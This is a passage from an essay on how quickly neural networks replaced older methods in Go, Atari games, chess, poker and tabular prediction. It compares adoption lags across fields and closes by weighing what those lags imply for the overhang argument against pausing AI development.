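Two groups produced strong move-prediction networks within weeks of each other, with Facebook close behind, probably because the necessary inputs were already available. Those inputs would very likely have led to programs stronger than Crazy Stone within a year or two even without DeepMind. But beating Lee Sedol as early as March 2016 also depended on the value network, months of training and Google's own chips. Nobody can say how long other groups would have taken to do the same, especially since those that followed could read DeepMind's methods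 in *Nature*.

### The lags

December 2014 is the best date for the first competitive result because that is when a network without search matched Monte Carlo programs making thousands of playouts per move. AlphaGo beat a professional 10 months later and Lee Sedol 15 months later. If the standard is a win against the best programs at full strength, the starting date is October 2015. Sutskever and Nair's network had matched the best move predictors in 2008, but it is a poor starting point because it could not play the game.

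The other lags are harder to apply to Go. AlphaGo never became a product, so the closest thing to a deployment is when Crazy Stone and Zen added neural networks in 2016, between 13 and 24 months after the first competitive result. If these two programs represent the field, the research lag is about the same. The follower lag, counted from DeepMind's announcement in January 2016, was less than a year for both programs.

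## Atari, chess and poker

Neural networks replaced older methods at very different speeds in other games. In Atari video games, deep networks overtook the older learning methods at the first serious attempt. The strongest chess program kept an evaluation function written by hand until 2020. In poker, the program that won most convincingly in 2017 used no neural network.

### TD-Gammon

A neural network had mastered backgammon long before. In 1992 Gerald Tesauro of IBM introduced TD-Gammon, which learned the game by playing against itself. Its network had a single hidden layer and estimated each side's chance of winning. Training moved each estimate towards the one the network gave a move later. If the network put White's chances at 60% in one position and at 70% after the next move, training pushed the first estimate towards 70%. Training moved the last estimate of each game towards the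 actual result, and over many games this correction spread back to earlier positions.

In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) call the play of the backgammon program TD-Gammon superhuman and explain why it led to so little further progress. Researchers had less success when they tried the same method on chess, Go and checkers. Many concluded that backgammon was a special case because its dice lead a program into a wide variety of positions without deliberate exploration. The dice may also make the chance of winning change more smoothly from one position to the next.

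Researchers also had a theoretical reason to avoid neural networks. They had shown that reinforcement learning could diverge when a neural network made the estimates, with the estimates running out of control instead of settling down. Most of the field therefore worked on linear methods, which had better guarantees that the estimates would settle. This was a sensible response, although the results didn't show that training with neural networks would usually fail.

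### Deep Q-learning

Mnih and his colleagues at DeepMind returned to the problem with a convolutional network they called a deep Q-network (DQN). Its input was the last four frames of an Atari 2600 game, each shrunk to 84 by 84 greyscale pixels. They cropped the frames to squares only because they used AlexNet's GPU program for convolutions, which required square images.

The network produces one number, Q(s, a), for each action a that the player can take in situation s. The number estimates the total future reward if the player takes that action and plays as well as possible afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. The program usually takes the action with the highest number, but sometimes it picks one at random to find out what happens. Training then uses the reward r and the new situation s′:

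target = r + γ × (highest Q in s′)

new weights = old weights + learning rate × (target − Q(s, a)) × gradient of Q(s, a)

The discount γ is slightly below 1. Suppose γ is 0.9, the player earns a reward of 1, and the best action in the new situation has a Q of 5. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 5, or 5.5. If the network's estimate was 4, training raises it toward 5.5.

Consecutive frames are nearly identical, and the program's own actions determine which frames come next. A program that has just started moving left will mostly train on frames from the left side of the screen. DQN reduced this problem with experience replay, an idea from 1993. It stored the last million frames of play and trained on random samples from them, so each training step mixed old and new frames. Mnih and colleagues had no proof that this would prevent divergence, but they saw no divergence in any of their seven games.

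The table gives average scores from the preprint. The earlier method is the better of two linear methods that used features hand-designed for Atari games. The human score is an expert's median after about two hours of play.

| Game | Random play | Best earlier linear method | DQN | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 354 | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Breakout | 1.2 | 6 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 0 | 159 | 470 | 368 |
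| Pong | −20.4 | −17 | 20 | −3 |
| Q*bert | 157 | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 271 | 581 | 3,690 |

An evolutionary method beat DQN on Space Invaders, with a best score of 1,720 to DQN's 1,075. The method relied on finding one fixed sequence of moves that worked, so it would probably have failed if the game had varied slightly.

The earlier methods for playing Atari games were weak. The best of them lost at Pong almost as badly as random play did. Researchers had only recently started using the games as a test, so nobody had spent decades tuning a program for them, as people had for chess.

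DeepMind extended the work to 49 games in a *Nature* paper of February 2015. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) reports that DQN beat earlier learning methods on 43 of them and reached more than 75% of a professional tester's level on over half, on a scale where random play is 0% and the tester is 100%. Applying this scale to the preprint's scores, with its own human expert as 100%, would give DQN about 560% on Breakout but only 6% on Seaquest, which requires planning over a much longer time. DQN performed much worse when the team switched off experience replay. A few games stayed difficult for years, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) dates success across a set of 57 games to 2020.

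### Why chess programs were hard to beat

Chess programs had been better than any human since around 1997, when Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. By 2015 the best human players had no realistic chance against a program on a smartphone, according to *Giraffe* (Lai, 2015), a master's thesis at Imperial College London.

The strongest programs all used alpha-beta search, which assumes that both sides play their best moves and skips moves that cannot affect the choice. Suppose White's first option leaves White a pawn ahead after Black's best reply. If the program then finds a reply to the second option that leaves White a pawn behind, it can drop that option without checking Black's other replies, because White already has something better. If the program tries the best moves first, looking four moves ahead requires checking a few thousand positions instead of about 1.5 million. Programmers therefore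 put a lot of work into guessing which moves to try first.

The evaluation function in these programs is a weighted sum of features that people chose:

value = w₁ × material + w₂ × king safety + w₃ × pawn structure + …

Simple programs count a queen as nine pawns and a rook as five. Lai divides the evaluation in Stockfish, the leading open-source program, into nine parts, including bonuses for the number of squares a piece can reach. The sum is reliable only in quiet positions. If the search stopped just after a queen had taken a pawn, the program would count the extra pawn but miss that another pawn was about to take the queen. It therefore keeps following captures until the position is quiet.

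A weighted sum like this takes very little time to calculate. A neural network might judge each position better, but it would slow the search. DeepMind faced the same trade-off with AlphaGo's policy network. A chess network also had to beat an evaluation function that programmers had tuned for decades, an obstacle Go networks never faced.

### Giraffe and DeepChess

Lai's program, Giraffe, kept alpha-beta search and replaced the weighted sum with a small network. It started from simple piece values and trained by self-play for about 72 hours on a 20-core machine. On a test of 1,500 positions that require general understanding rather than long calculation, its score rose from about 6,000 to 9,500 out of 15,000. This score was comparable to those of the best programs when Giraffe had enough time to examine as many positions as they did. Under normal conditions it played at about the level of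 an International Master, far below Stockfish.

A year later, a network matched a grandmaster-level chess program for the first time. In *DeepChess*, which won an award at a 2016 conference, David, Netanyahu and Wolf (2017) trained a network to pick the better of two positions. They used 3.9 million positions from games between computers, then trained a smaller, faster network to imitate the large one. Finally, they replaced the evaluation function of Falcon, a program that had come second in the 2008 world speed championship, with the smaller network.

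The network was still four times slower than the function it replaced. With equal time, it scored 51.5 to 48.5 against the original Falcon over 100 games, which is too close to show which was stronger. With four times as much time, it won 63.5 to 36.5, a difference of about 96 Elo points. The network was clearly better at evaluating positions, but its slowness cancelled nearly all of that advantage. Falcon was also not the strongest program of 2016, so a Stockfish developer had little reason to switch.

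David and colleagues also wrote that Monte Carlo search, which had worked well in Go, was not applicable to chess. A chess position can look good after almost every reply but be lost after one, and averaging many continuations can hide that reply. DeepMind's next program nevertheless used Monte Carlo search to play chess.

### AlphaZero's disputed match

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, December 2017) introduced AlphaZero, a more general version of AlphaGo Zero that also started with only the rules. The same method also learned shogi, or Japanese chess, and beat the program Elmo in 90 of 100 games.

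AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, but it used 5,000 of Google's TPUs to play the training games. Playing those games on a single TPU would have taken more than two years. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It examined about 80,000 positions per second, while Stockfish examined about 70 million.

Silver and colleagues suggest that the type of search helped. A network's evaluation of a position is sometimes badly wrong. Alpha-beta search picks a move based on the best and worst outcomes it finds, so a single large error can decide the move. Monte Carlo search averages over many positions, so the errors partly cancel out.

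Many chess programmers thought the match unfair. Pineta's *Reaction from Stockfish Author (statement)* reproduces a comment that Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, sent to Chess.com. Romstad pointed out that each program had exactly one minute per move, which made it useless for Stockfish to decide when to take extra time, a feature its developers had put a lot of effort into. He added that the version was a year old and ran with far more search threads than anyone had properly tested. According to chess24, other critics objected that Stockfish had too little memory for storing positions it had already examined.

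DeepMind (2018) answered with a 1,000-game match in which each side had three hours plus 15 seconds per move. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores with 32 times as much memory for stored positions as before, the same settings it had used to win a major championship. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost six and drew the rest. It also won when Stockfish had ten times as long to think, and got almost the same result against a newer version of Stockfish, according to *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (2018).

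The scores suggest that the critics were partly right. AlphaZero scored 64% in the first match, a lead of about 100 Elo points, and 57.45% in the rematch, a lead of about 52 points. The conditions of the first match had probably exaggerated AlphaZero's advantage, but it was still the stronger program under conditions that Stockfish's own developers would have recognised.

AlphaZero's and Stockfish's hardware was harder to compare. AlphaZero played on four TPUs, and DeepMind said each was about as fast as a high-end graphics card. Stockfish could not use such chips, and most people who analysed chess at home did not have four of them.

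### Leela Chess Zero

DeepMind published AlphaZero's method but not the program. In early 2018 Gary Linscott, who had helped found Stockfish's testing system, started an open-source project to reproduce it. Volunteers supplied the computers, as they did for Leela Zero in Go. The new program, Leela Chess Zero, beat Stockfish in the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship in May 2019 and again in April 2020. Stockfish, which did not yet use a neural network, won the title back that summer.

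After Leela's results, DeepMind's match conditions were no longer a reason for doubt. But Leela needed a good graphics card to play at this level, while Stockfish was about as strong on ordinary processors. Stockfish's developers could not simply copy Leela's large network, because it would have made alpha-beta search far too slow.

### How NNUE made a network fast enough

The solution came from shogi, where programmers already learned evaluations from data. One shogi program that Silver and colleagues describe had learned weights for a million features from expert games. In 2018 Yu Nasu designed a small shogi network called NNUE, or "efficiently updatable neural network". Another Japanese programmer, known as nodchip, later adapted it for Stockfish.

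Most of an NNUE network's weights are in its first layer, whose inputs are yes-or-no facts such as "there is a white knight on g1". A unit in that layer adds up the weights of the facts that are true. A normal move changes only two or three of those facts, so the program does not need to add everything up again:

new total = old total − weight of the old square + weight of the new square

Suppose a unit's total is 2.3, its weight for a white knight on g1 is 0.4 and its weight for one on f3 is 0.9. When the knight moves from g1 to f3, the total becomes 2.3 − 0.4 + 0.9, or 2.8. A capture needs one more subtraction. At the start of a game, a full calculation would add 32 weights for every unit. The program must still recalculate the later layers after each move, but they are very small.

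Each of Stockfish's actual inputs combines a piece's square with the position of a king, so a king move requires a larger recalculation. David and colleagues had used part of the same idea in 2016, saving time by skipping the inputs for absent pieces.

The developers trained the network on evaluations from moderately deep searches of millions of positions, so it learned to estimate the result of such a search without running it. Older speech recognisers had also supplied training labels for neural networks.

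Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* announced on 6 August 2020 that the network had become part of the program's code. In 60,000 very fast games on a single thread, the new version was 92.8 ± 2.1 Elo points stronger than the old one. In 40,000 slower games on eight threads, it was 89.5 points stronger. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, the network roughly halved the speed of the search, so its evaluations were accurate enough to more than make up for the lost depth.

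*The 19th Top Chess Engine Championship, TCEC19*, a report on a contest that began the same day, called the prospect of NNUE in Stockfish a radical change to the program's architecture. NNUE changed how Stockfish evaluated positions, but the developers kept alpha-beta search and all the tricks for ordering moves. They replaced a single component, as speech engineers had done. NNUE's success showed that a network did not need Monte Carlo search to be useful in chess, despite the concern about large errors.

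### Removing the old evaluation

Stockfish at first kept its hand-written evaluation alongside the neural network. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200806-1946* records a change, made on the day of the announcement, that limited the network to positions where the two sides had roughly equal material. In other positions, Stockfish used the old function because it was quicker and one side was usually winning anyway.

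Stockfish 12, the first release with NNUE, came out in September 2020. Doggers compares it with Stockfish 11 in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, so the 130-point gain includes other improvements as well as the network. The next year, Leela's team supplied billions of positions for training Stockfish 14's network, according to the Chess Programming Wiki. Leela's method came from DeepMind's paper, so some of what AlphaZero's developers had learned reached ordinary processors through Stockfish.

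By 2023 the old evaluation made up about a quarter of Stockfish's code, but the program used it only in positions where one side was far ahead. Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation* gives the developers' reasons for deleting it. They had hoped that the old code would lead to improvements in the network or the search, but it had not. In three tests of 100,000 games each, removing it lowered the program's rating by 1.7 to 2.4 Elo points, a loss they accepted to make the code simpler.

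The best evidence for when Stockfish removed its old evaluation is the timestamp on the change itself, 11 July 2023, in *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux* (2023). Version 16.1, released in February 2024, was therefore the first full release without the old evaluation. Other sources differ on the date. The Chess Programming Wiki connects the removal with version 16, released on 30 June 2023, while Stockfish's documentation, quoted in *SF wiki exploration*, gives August 2023. The documentation also puts the old evaluation about 250 Elo points behind the network.

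### Poker with and without networks

Unlike chess and Go players, poker players cannot see everything in the game, because their opponents' cards are hidden. A good program has to vary its play so that its bets do not reveal its hand. The standard method before deep learning was counterfactual regret minimisation. The program plays against itself and records its regret for each action, which is how much more it would have won by choosing that action. It then chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets. If betting has a regret of 30, calling 10 and folding −5, it bets 75% of the time, calls 25% and never folds. With two players, the average of its strategies over many rounds approaches one that no opponent can exploit.

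Two programs beat professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em within a few weeks of each other. One of them, DeepStack, came from the University of Alberta and two Czech universities and used neural networks. It calculated a new strategy at every decision but looked only a few actions ahead. Where it stopped looking ahead, a network served as the evaluation function, estimating how much each possible hand was worth given what both players were likely to hold. The network was trained on millions of randomly generated situations that had been solved with regret minimisation.

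DeepStack played 33 professionals in November and December 2016 and won by an average of 49 big blinds per 100 hands (a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets). Only 11 completed the 3,000 hands the organisers asked for. DeepStack beat all 11, but one of those wins was small enough to be luck.

Libratus, a poker program from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four leading specialists in January 2017 without using a neural network. It won by about 15 big blinds per 100 hands over 120,000 hands. Its creators had used a supercomputer to work out a strategy for a simplified version of the game. During play, Libratus calculated a more detailed strategy for the later rounds of each hand. Overnight, it worked out better responses to bet sizes that its opponents had used but its strategy had not covered.

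DeepStack won by a larger margin, but Libratus's victory is better evidence of strength because it faced stronger opponents over many more hands. DeepStack's network greatly reduced the computation needed, and the program could play on a single gaming graphics card. Even so, poker researchers had no need to switch to deep learning. In 2019 Pluribus, a successor to Libratus, beat professionals at six-player poker, and like Libratus it used no deep networks.

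### The lags in Atari and chess

DeepMind published the first competitive deep learning result in Atari games in a preprint in December 2013. Fourteen months later, it had extended the method from seven games to 49. Atari had no public service to convert and no annual contest whose entries could be counted, so the deployment and research lags cannot be measured as they are in other fields. The earlier methods were at most a few years old, and researchers had little to lose by dropping them.

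In chess, Stockfish's adoption of NNUE comes closest to a large deployment, because players and chess websites used the program widely. The lag before that adoption depends heavily on which result counts as the start.

| Starting date | Result | Months to adoption, August 2020 | Months to removal of the old evaluation, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2015 | Giraffe's evaluation compares well with those of top programs | 59 | 94 |
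| September 2016 | DeepChess draws level with Falcon | 47 | 82 |
| December 2017 | AlphaZero beats Stockfish | 32 | 67 |
| May 2019 | Leela wins the championship final | 15 | 50 |
| July 2020 | Stockfish with NNUE appears stronger than Stockfish without it | Under 1 | 36 |

December 2017 fits the definition best because AlphaZero then beat the strongest kind of opponent available, though under flawed conditions. Giraffe was not a strong program overall, and Falcon was not a leading one by 2016. The deployment lag is therefore 32 months, longer than the 22 months for speech or the 24 months for translation at Google.

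Stockfish's developers couldn't use AlphaZero as an alternative, though, because it needed special chips and a different kind of search. The first public test in which the NNUE version seemed stronger than the original on ordinary processors was on 16 July 2020, and the developers adopted it three weeks later. Most of the 32 months therefore went into making a network fast enough, and very little into persuading people to use it.

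## Why some fields switched faster than others

Stockfish adopted a neural network 32 months after AlphaZero beat it, while most object-detection teams changed methods within nine months of R-CNN's release. The table compares these lags with those of the other fields. An asterisk marks a date or lag that depends on judgement, usually about which early result deserved serious attention.

| Field | First competitive result | Research lag | First large deployment | Deployment lag | Follower lag |
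|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | October 2010* | About 30 months* | August 2012 | 22 months* | At most 10 to 23 months* |
| Image classification | October 2012 | At most 13 months | May 2013 | 7 months | Not known |
| Object detection | November 2013 | At most 9 months | Not known | Not known | Not known |
| Translation | September 2014* | 23 to 36 months* | May 2015* | 8 months* | 18 to 27 months* |
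| Go | December 2014* | 13 to 24 months* | 2016* | 13 to 24 months* | Under 12 months* |
| Chess | December 2017* | Not known | August 2020 | 32 months* | Not known |

The launch dates are mostly firm because companies and developers announced them. Most of the uncertainty in the deployment lags comes from the choice of starting date. Other defensible starting dates could put the lag anywhere from 12 to 32 months for speech, and from under one month to 59 months for chess. The lag for translation also depends on which company's launch is counted, since Google's came 16 months after Baidu's. The deployment lags are therefore too uncertain to rank the fields.

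The research lags are a better basis for comparison. Both ImageNet tasks switched in about a year or less. Translation could have switched as quickly only if we start counting in September 2015. The short lag for image classification also assumes that we don't start counting from the 2011 traffic-sign contest.

Six cases are too few to distinguish statistically between five explanations, especially since the same people and companies appear in several of the cases. They can still show where an explanation predicts the wrong order. The next table gives the facts each explanation relies on.

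| Field | What the network replaced | Shared public test | First gain | Running cost at first | Data already available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | Acoustic model | Test sets, no annual contest | 16% fewer wrong sentences | Slower than live speech | Yes |
| Image classification | Whole pipeline | Annual contest | 37% fewer errors | No live answer needed | Yes |
| Object detection | Hand-designed features | Annual contest | mAP of 50.2%, against 35.1% | 13 seconds per photograph | Too little on its own |
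| Translation | Nearly everything | Annual contest | Roughly level | Ten seconds per sentence at Google | Yes, for major languages |
| Go | Move patterns, then evaluation | Matches between programs | Level with programs on short searches | Fewer positions searched | Yes |
| Chess | Evaluation function | Matches between programs | 64% of points against Stockfish | Special chips | Programs could generate it |

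### One component or the whole system

Some fields may have switched sooner because engineers could replace one part of a system and keep the rest. Go fits this explanation best, since Crazy Stone and Zen kept their tree search and added networks within a year of DeepMind's announcement. The explanation works least well for image classification, where AlexNet replaced the descriptors, Fisher vectors and classifiers all at once, yet networks took over the contest faster than they took over speech recognition, where they had to replace only one component.

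How quickly a field switched may have depended more on what else relied on the old system than on how much of that system had to be replaced. An ImageNet entry returns five labels for a photograph, and nobody else's software relies on how it chose them. Google Translate had many translation models in daily use, and most of the work of replacing them came after the first neural model launched.

### A shared public test

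*The Benchmarking Epistemology*, a 2025 paper on how researchers evaluate machine learning, describes a benchmark as a combination of a prediction problem, a dataset split into training and test parts, a scoring method and a public ranking. It credits DARPA, the US military's research agency, with making such shared tests the norm in AI research.

Image classification is the best evidence that benchmarks were important. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine-learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson says that deep learning might have taken many more years to gain acceptance without benchmarks such as ImageNet. He recalls that deep learning carried a stigma, and that people started to change their minds only after it achieved striking results on a test they understood.

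A public test speeds up a switch when it rewards what the new method already does well. ImageNet ranked classification teams by accuracy alone. Stockfish's developers adopted a neural network late, even though they test changes over tens of thousands of games and so had better measurements than almost anyone. This is probably because a chess program plays against a clock and loses games if its network is too slow.

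This also makes a fast switch weaker evidence of good judgement. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) cites Koch and Peterson's observation that support vector machines, boosting and several other approaches faded rapidly from AI research around 2014. Koch and Peterson partly blame benchmarks that reward accuracy above everything else, because extra computing power and data reliably make neural networks more accurate and help other methods less. The objection has some merit, but it does not explain away the ImageNet result, because Google, which had a product to improve, found a large advantage for neural networks on its own test photographs within months.

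### The size of the first gain

Fields may have switched faster when early neural networks improved more on older methods. Image classification again fits this explanation best, because AlexNet made 37% fewer errors than the runner-up and most contest entrants used neural networks a year later. The slow switch in translation fits too, because the first neural translators only matched the best statistical systems. Speech fits least well. Microsoft's network reduced errors on Switchboard by about a third, almost as large a cut as AlexNet's, but most speech groups seem to have switched about 20 months later. That date could be wrong by a year or more, so speech is only weak evidence against the explanation.

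Language researchers had an extra reason for caution because deep learning had brought smaller gains in most of their tasks than it had elsewhere. Christopher Manning of Stanford, president of their main professional association in 2015, wrote that the "full force of the tsunami" of deep learning hit their conferences that year. At a workshop that summer, another researcher suggested that deep learning was about to overrun the field. In *Computational Linguistics and Deep Learning*, Manning (2015) told his colleagues not to panic. He wrote that, apart from speech recognition, language tasks had not seen the sudden error reductions of 25% or 50% that deep learning had brought elsewhere, and that dramatic gains might be possible only in signal processing.

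Manning also thought that most of the gains so far had come from word vectors rather than depth. A word vector is a list of numbers that places words with similar uses close together, so a program that has learned something about "hotel" can apply part of it to "motel". Researchers could add these vectors to an existing system without building a deep network. He cited neural translation as an early sign of what deep systems could do.

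He described 2015 fairly and said only that the gains could easily stay modest. A year later, human judges at WMT preferred Edinburgh's neural systems to its older ones by wide margins. The size of the first gain therefore predicts how soon researchers will switch better than it predicts how good the method will become.

### The cost of running the network

Chess is the clearest example of how the computation needed to run a network affected when a field switched, though it is the weakest example of public tests speeding the change. Stockfish's developers adopted a network within weeks of the first sign that one was stronger on ordinary processors.

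Baidu's translation service fits this explanation worst, because Baidu launched neural translation long before Google did, while Google waited for its own chips. But Baidu did not say how many requests its network handled, so its costs may have been much lower than Google's.

The computation needed to run a model explains delays in deployment much better than delays in research. R-CNN was slow, but most detection teams switched to similar methods because the detection contest ranked entries by precision and recall rather than speed.

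### Whether the data already existed

Object detection supports this explanation best, because teams had few labelled bounding boxes to train on and switched once R-CNN had shown how to pre-train on ImageNet's classification data. Chess fits it worst, because the switch was slow even though a program can generate as many training games as its computing power allows.

The parallel texts for translation had also been available for years before neural systems took over. Nearly every field in the table had suitable data, so data alone cannot explain why some switched sooner than others. The effect of having too little data is easier to see within translation, where early neural systems struggled with Finnish and Turkish, which had less parallel text.

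### Whether earlier fields showed the way

The research lags in the first table fall from speech to detection, then rise again for translation, which suggests that not every success made the next field quicker to switch.

Tools and techniques moved between fields. DeepMind's Atari player used AlexNet's convolution program, and Edinburgh's translators used dropout. Google's translation team took 8-bit arithmetic and wordpieces from work on speech. It ran its system on chips that Google had started designing for voice search and also used to run AlphaGo.

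Researchers also moved between fields. Ilya Sutskever worked on Go in 2008, image classification in 2012 and translation in 2014, and Hinton's group in Toronto contributed to the breakthroughs in speech and vision. The clearest example of hiring, Apple's recruitment of Alex Acero from Microsoft, spread knowledge between companies but within speech recognition.

These transfers probably made the first competitive result in each new field arrive sooner. The lags don't capture this benefit because they are measured from that result. For example, R-CNN used a network of AlexNet's design, but detection's research lag excludes the 13 months between the two. Chips also got cheaper over the same years, and the dates alone are not enough to separate that effect from the influence of earlier successes.

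Experts in each field also had to decide whether to give up methods they knew well. In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Bao, Lu and Li (2025) studied 5,359 researchers who had published at ICML or NeurIPS, two leading machine-learning conferences, between 2003 and 2012. They followed the researchers' papers at these conferences until 2022 and scored how closely each year's work resembled the same person's earlier work. Researchers who were already successful, or who worked in established teams, changed direction more slowly.

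After deep learning took off, a similarity score 10 points higher was associated with a citation rank about 1.8 points lower out of 100, compared with the earlier period. It was also associated with roughly 0.3 more papers a year. Staying with a familiar subject may therefore still have helped researchers publish, which would have given them a sensible reason not to switch. The study shows only an association, and its model explains about 3% of the variation in citation rank.

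New researchers had less work in older methods to give up, and newcomers entered most of the neural networks in the 2013 ImageNet competition. A similar change may have happened more gradually in speech and language research. *NLP4NLP+5* (Mariani, Francopoulo and colleagues, 2022) examined about 85,000 papers from 34 conferences and journals. The share of each year's authors who were publishing in these venues for the first time fell to about 32% in 2011, then rose to 43% by 2020. Retirements and the field's growth could also explain part of that rise.

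### The share of papers using deep learning

Publication counts cover many more researchers than contests do, and they show a slower change. Jordi Pont-Tuset, a computer-vision researcher, searched paper titles from CVPR and ICCV, two of the field's main conferences, for words connected with deep learning.

| Conference | Matching titles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| CVPR 2013 | 4 of 471 | 0.85% |
| ICCV 2013 | 7 of 455 | 1.5% |
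| CVPR 2014 | 20 of 540 | 3.7% |
| CVPR 2015 | 87 of 602 | 14.5% |
| ICCV 2015 | 76 of 526 | 14.4% |
| CVPR 2016 | 151 of 643 | 23.5% |

In 2013, 16 of 18 ImageNet classification teams used convolutional networks, but under 2% of these titles mentioned deep learning. Titles miss many papers that used it. For example, the R-CNN paper's title, *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, contains no obvious deep-learning term. But the undercount probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because vision researchers work on many problems besides classification, and they switched to deep learning later on some of them.

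*Deep learning, deep change?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2018) used groups of related words to identify deep-learning papers among about 134,000 computer science abstracts. The share of deep-learning papers rose from 3% before 2012 to 15% afterwards, with increases in virtually every subject. Nesta, the British innovation foundation where the three researchers worked, reports fast uptake in vision, sound and language, where the data is not arranged in columns.

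Word counts can also understate how far a field had switched. Mariani and colleagues found that "hidden Markov model" appeared in more speech and language papers than "neural network" until 2015, although a burst of neural papers had begun in 2013. A speech researcher who had switched to the hybrid design would still have written about hidden Markov models, because the design kept them. *Delineating Knowledge Domains in the Scientific Literature Using Visual Information* (2019) treats a diagram of a neural network as better evidence than a mention that an author used one, because it is easy to mention a method without using it.

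Other sciences also adopted deep learning, without necessarily dropping their existing methods. In *Deep Learning in Science*, Bianchini, Müller and Pelletier (2020) found that the use of deep learning grew exponentially across all sciences. In *Oil & Water?*, Duede, Dolan and colleagues (2024) looked at AI more broadly in some 80 million publications and found a roughly thirteenfold rise between 1985 and 2022. The AI papers spread through every field, but their content remained distinct from the field's other research. According to *From inference to prediction* (2026), deep learning has grown faster than total scientific output in all four broad domains of science since 2015, while medicine still relies heavily on logistic regression. That older method estimates how much each factor, such as smoking, changes the odds of an outcome, which is often what medical researchers want to know.

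### The fields that histories leave out

People remember speech, vision, translation and Go as cases of rapid change partly because neural networks succeeded there. Looking only at such fields makes switching seem faster and more certain than it was across all fields.

Studying only the fields that switched to neural networks can make the change look faster and more widespread than it was. Suppose ten fields try neural networks. Six switch after 10, 12, 18, 24, 30 and 32 months, and the other four, or 40%, are still using older methods after ten years. The median time to switch is 21 months for the six fields that switched, but 31 months for all ten.

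The choice of fields also affects the five explanations. Fields where older methods won could have had public tests too, so a public test may look like a cause of fast switching simply because the well-known switches had one. Poker is a partial check, because programs without deep networks were still beating professionals in 2019. Prediction from tables of data is a better check, because it is a common use of machine learning and older methods stayed competitive there for much longer.

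### Prediction from tables

A bank's table of past loans might have one row per customer and columns for age, income, existing debt and whether the customer repaid. The task is to predict whether new customers will repay. The leading older methods use decision trees, which sort rows by a series of questions such as "Is income above £30,000?"

Gradient boosting builds many small trees in sequence, each trained on the errors that remain. Suppose a house sold for £330,000 and the first tree predicts £300,000. The second tree, trained on errors like this one, predicts a correction of £20,000 for houses of this type. If the program applies half of every correction, its prediction rises to £310,000, and the third tree is trained on the remaining £20,000 error.

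Ten years after AlexNet, *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (2022) compared the two approaches on a new benchmark, with an extensive search for good settings for each method. Tree-based models still performed best on medium-sized tables, even without counting their faster training. Boosting kept its advantage on this task even though, as Koch and Peterson observed, it had faded from AI conferences.

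Deep learning probably replaced older methods more slowly on tables than on images partly because a table's columns are already features. AlexNet gained its advantage by learning useful features from raw pixels, but someone has usually chosen the columns of a loan table because they are informative. A convolutional filter can also detect the same edge anywhere in a photograph, while columns such as age and income share no comparable pattern.

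Of the five explanations, the size of the first gain explains this case best, since data scientists had no gain to switch for. The component explanation fits poorly, because a program that turns rows into predictions should be easy to replace. The benchmark study also criticised the field's lack of an established test, which fits the view that shared tests speed up a switch. But trees did better on the study's own test, so a benchmark does not automatically favour deep learning.

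Neural networks have since done better on tabular data. *TabArena* (2025) compared 16 kinds of model on 51 datasets, selected from 1,053, in about 25 million runs. Neural networks designed for tables performed about as well as gradient-boosted trees or better. So did foundation models on small datasets. These are networks trained in advance on many other tables, and they can make predictions for a new table from its labelled rows without further training.

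*TabAbax* (2026), a technical report on one such model, gives later TabArena results as Elo ratings, the scale used for chess programs. In one comparison, four methods near the middle of the ranking are too close to separate, each beating other methods about 56% of the time.

| Method | Type | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 | Foundation model | 1,176 |
| TabPFN-2.6 | Foundation model | 1,174 |
| TabM, tuned and combined | Neural network | 1,171 |
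| CatBoost, tuned and combined | Gradient-boosted trees | 1,169 |

The margins of error are between 23 and 41 points. The foundation models used their default settings, while the other two needed tuning and averaged several versions.

A larger comparison in the same report, with 99 methods on all 51 datasets, is less favourable to trees. Kumo-Tabular, run with its default settings, won about 95% of its comparisons with other methods, and EXAONE-Tabular won 87%. Trees could still be the better choice for some users, because TabArena covers small and medium-sized tables and its organisers warn that adding hand-designed features could change the ranking.

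Tree-based methods stayed competitive on tabular data for about 13 years after AlexNet. If TabArena marks the first competitive deep learning result on such data, the research lag would begin only in 2025.

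## Do these lags show how fast an overhang spreads?

The history of deep learning can look like a warning against pausing AI development. Someone who used it that way would reason in four steps:

1. While most researchers ignored neural networks, computing power, data and unused ideas piled up.
2. Around 2012, AlexNet and the speech results showed people how to use that stock.
3. Researchers and companies then dropped older methods in one field after another, mostly within three years of the first competitive result.
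4. If governments stopped developers from training larger AI systems and the same inputs piled up again, the end of the pause would bring equally fast change.

The first three steps are roughly right. The fourth depends on whether the years before 2012 resembled a pause, and on whether the lags measure the kind of change people worry about.

### The argument in the debate over a pause

Opponents of a pause usually make the overhang argument without citing this history. AI Impacts illustrates their concern with a hypothetical five-year worldwide ban on progress in AI capabilities. Chips keep improving during the ban, so developers can train much larger systems as soon as it ends, and capabilities rise rapidly towards the old trend. Safety researchers then have less time to study each new generation of systems than they would have had without a ban. Some opponents expect capabilities to jump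 almost overnight, and add that a society that foresaw this might never dare to end the pause.

According to *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, the overhang argument requires progress to rebound so fast after a pause that safety research ends up further behind, at the same level of capabilities, than if nobody had paused. A temporary speed-up alone is not enough. The post objects that this assumes a second-order effect (the rebound) outweighs the first-order one (the delay), which is sometimes true but should not be the starting assumption.

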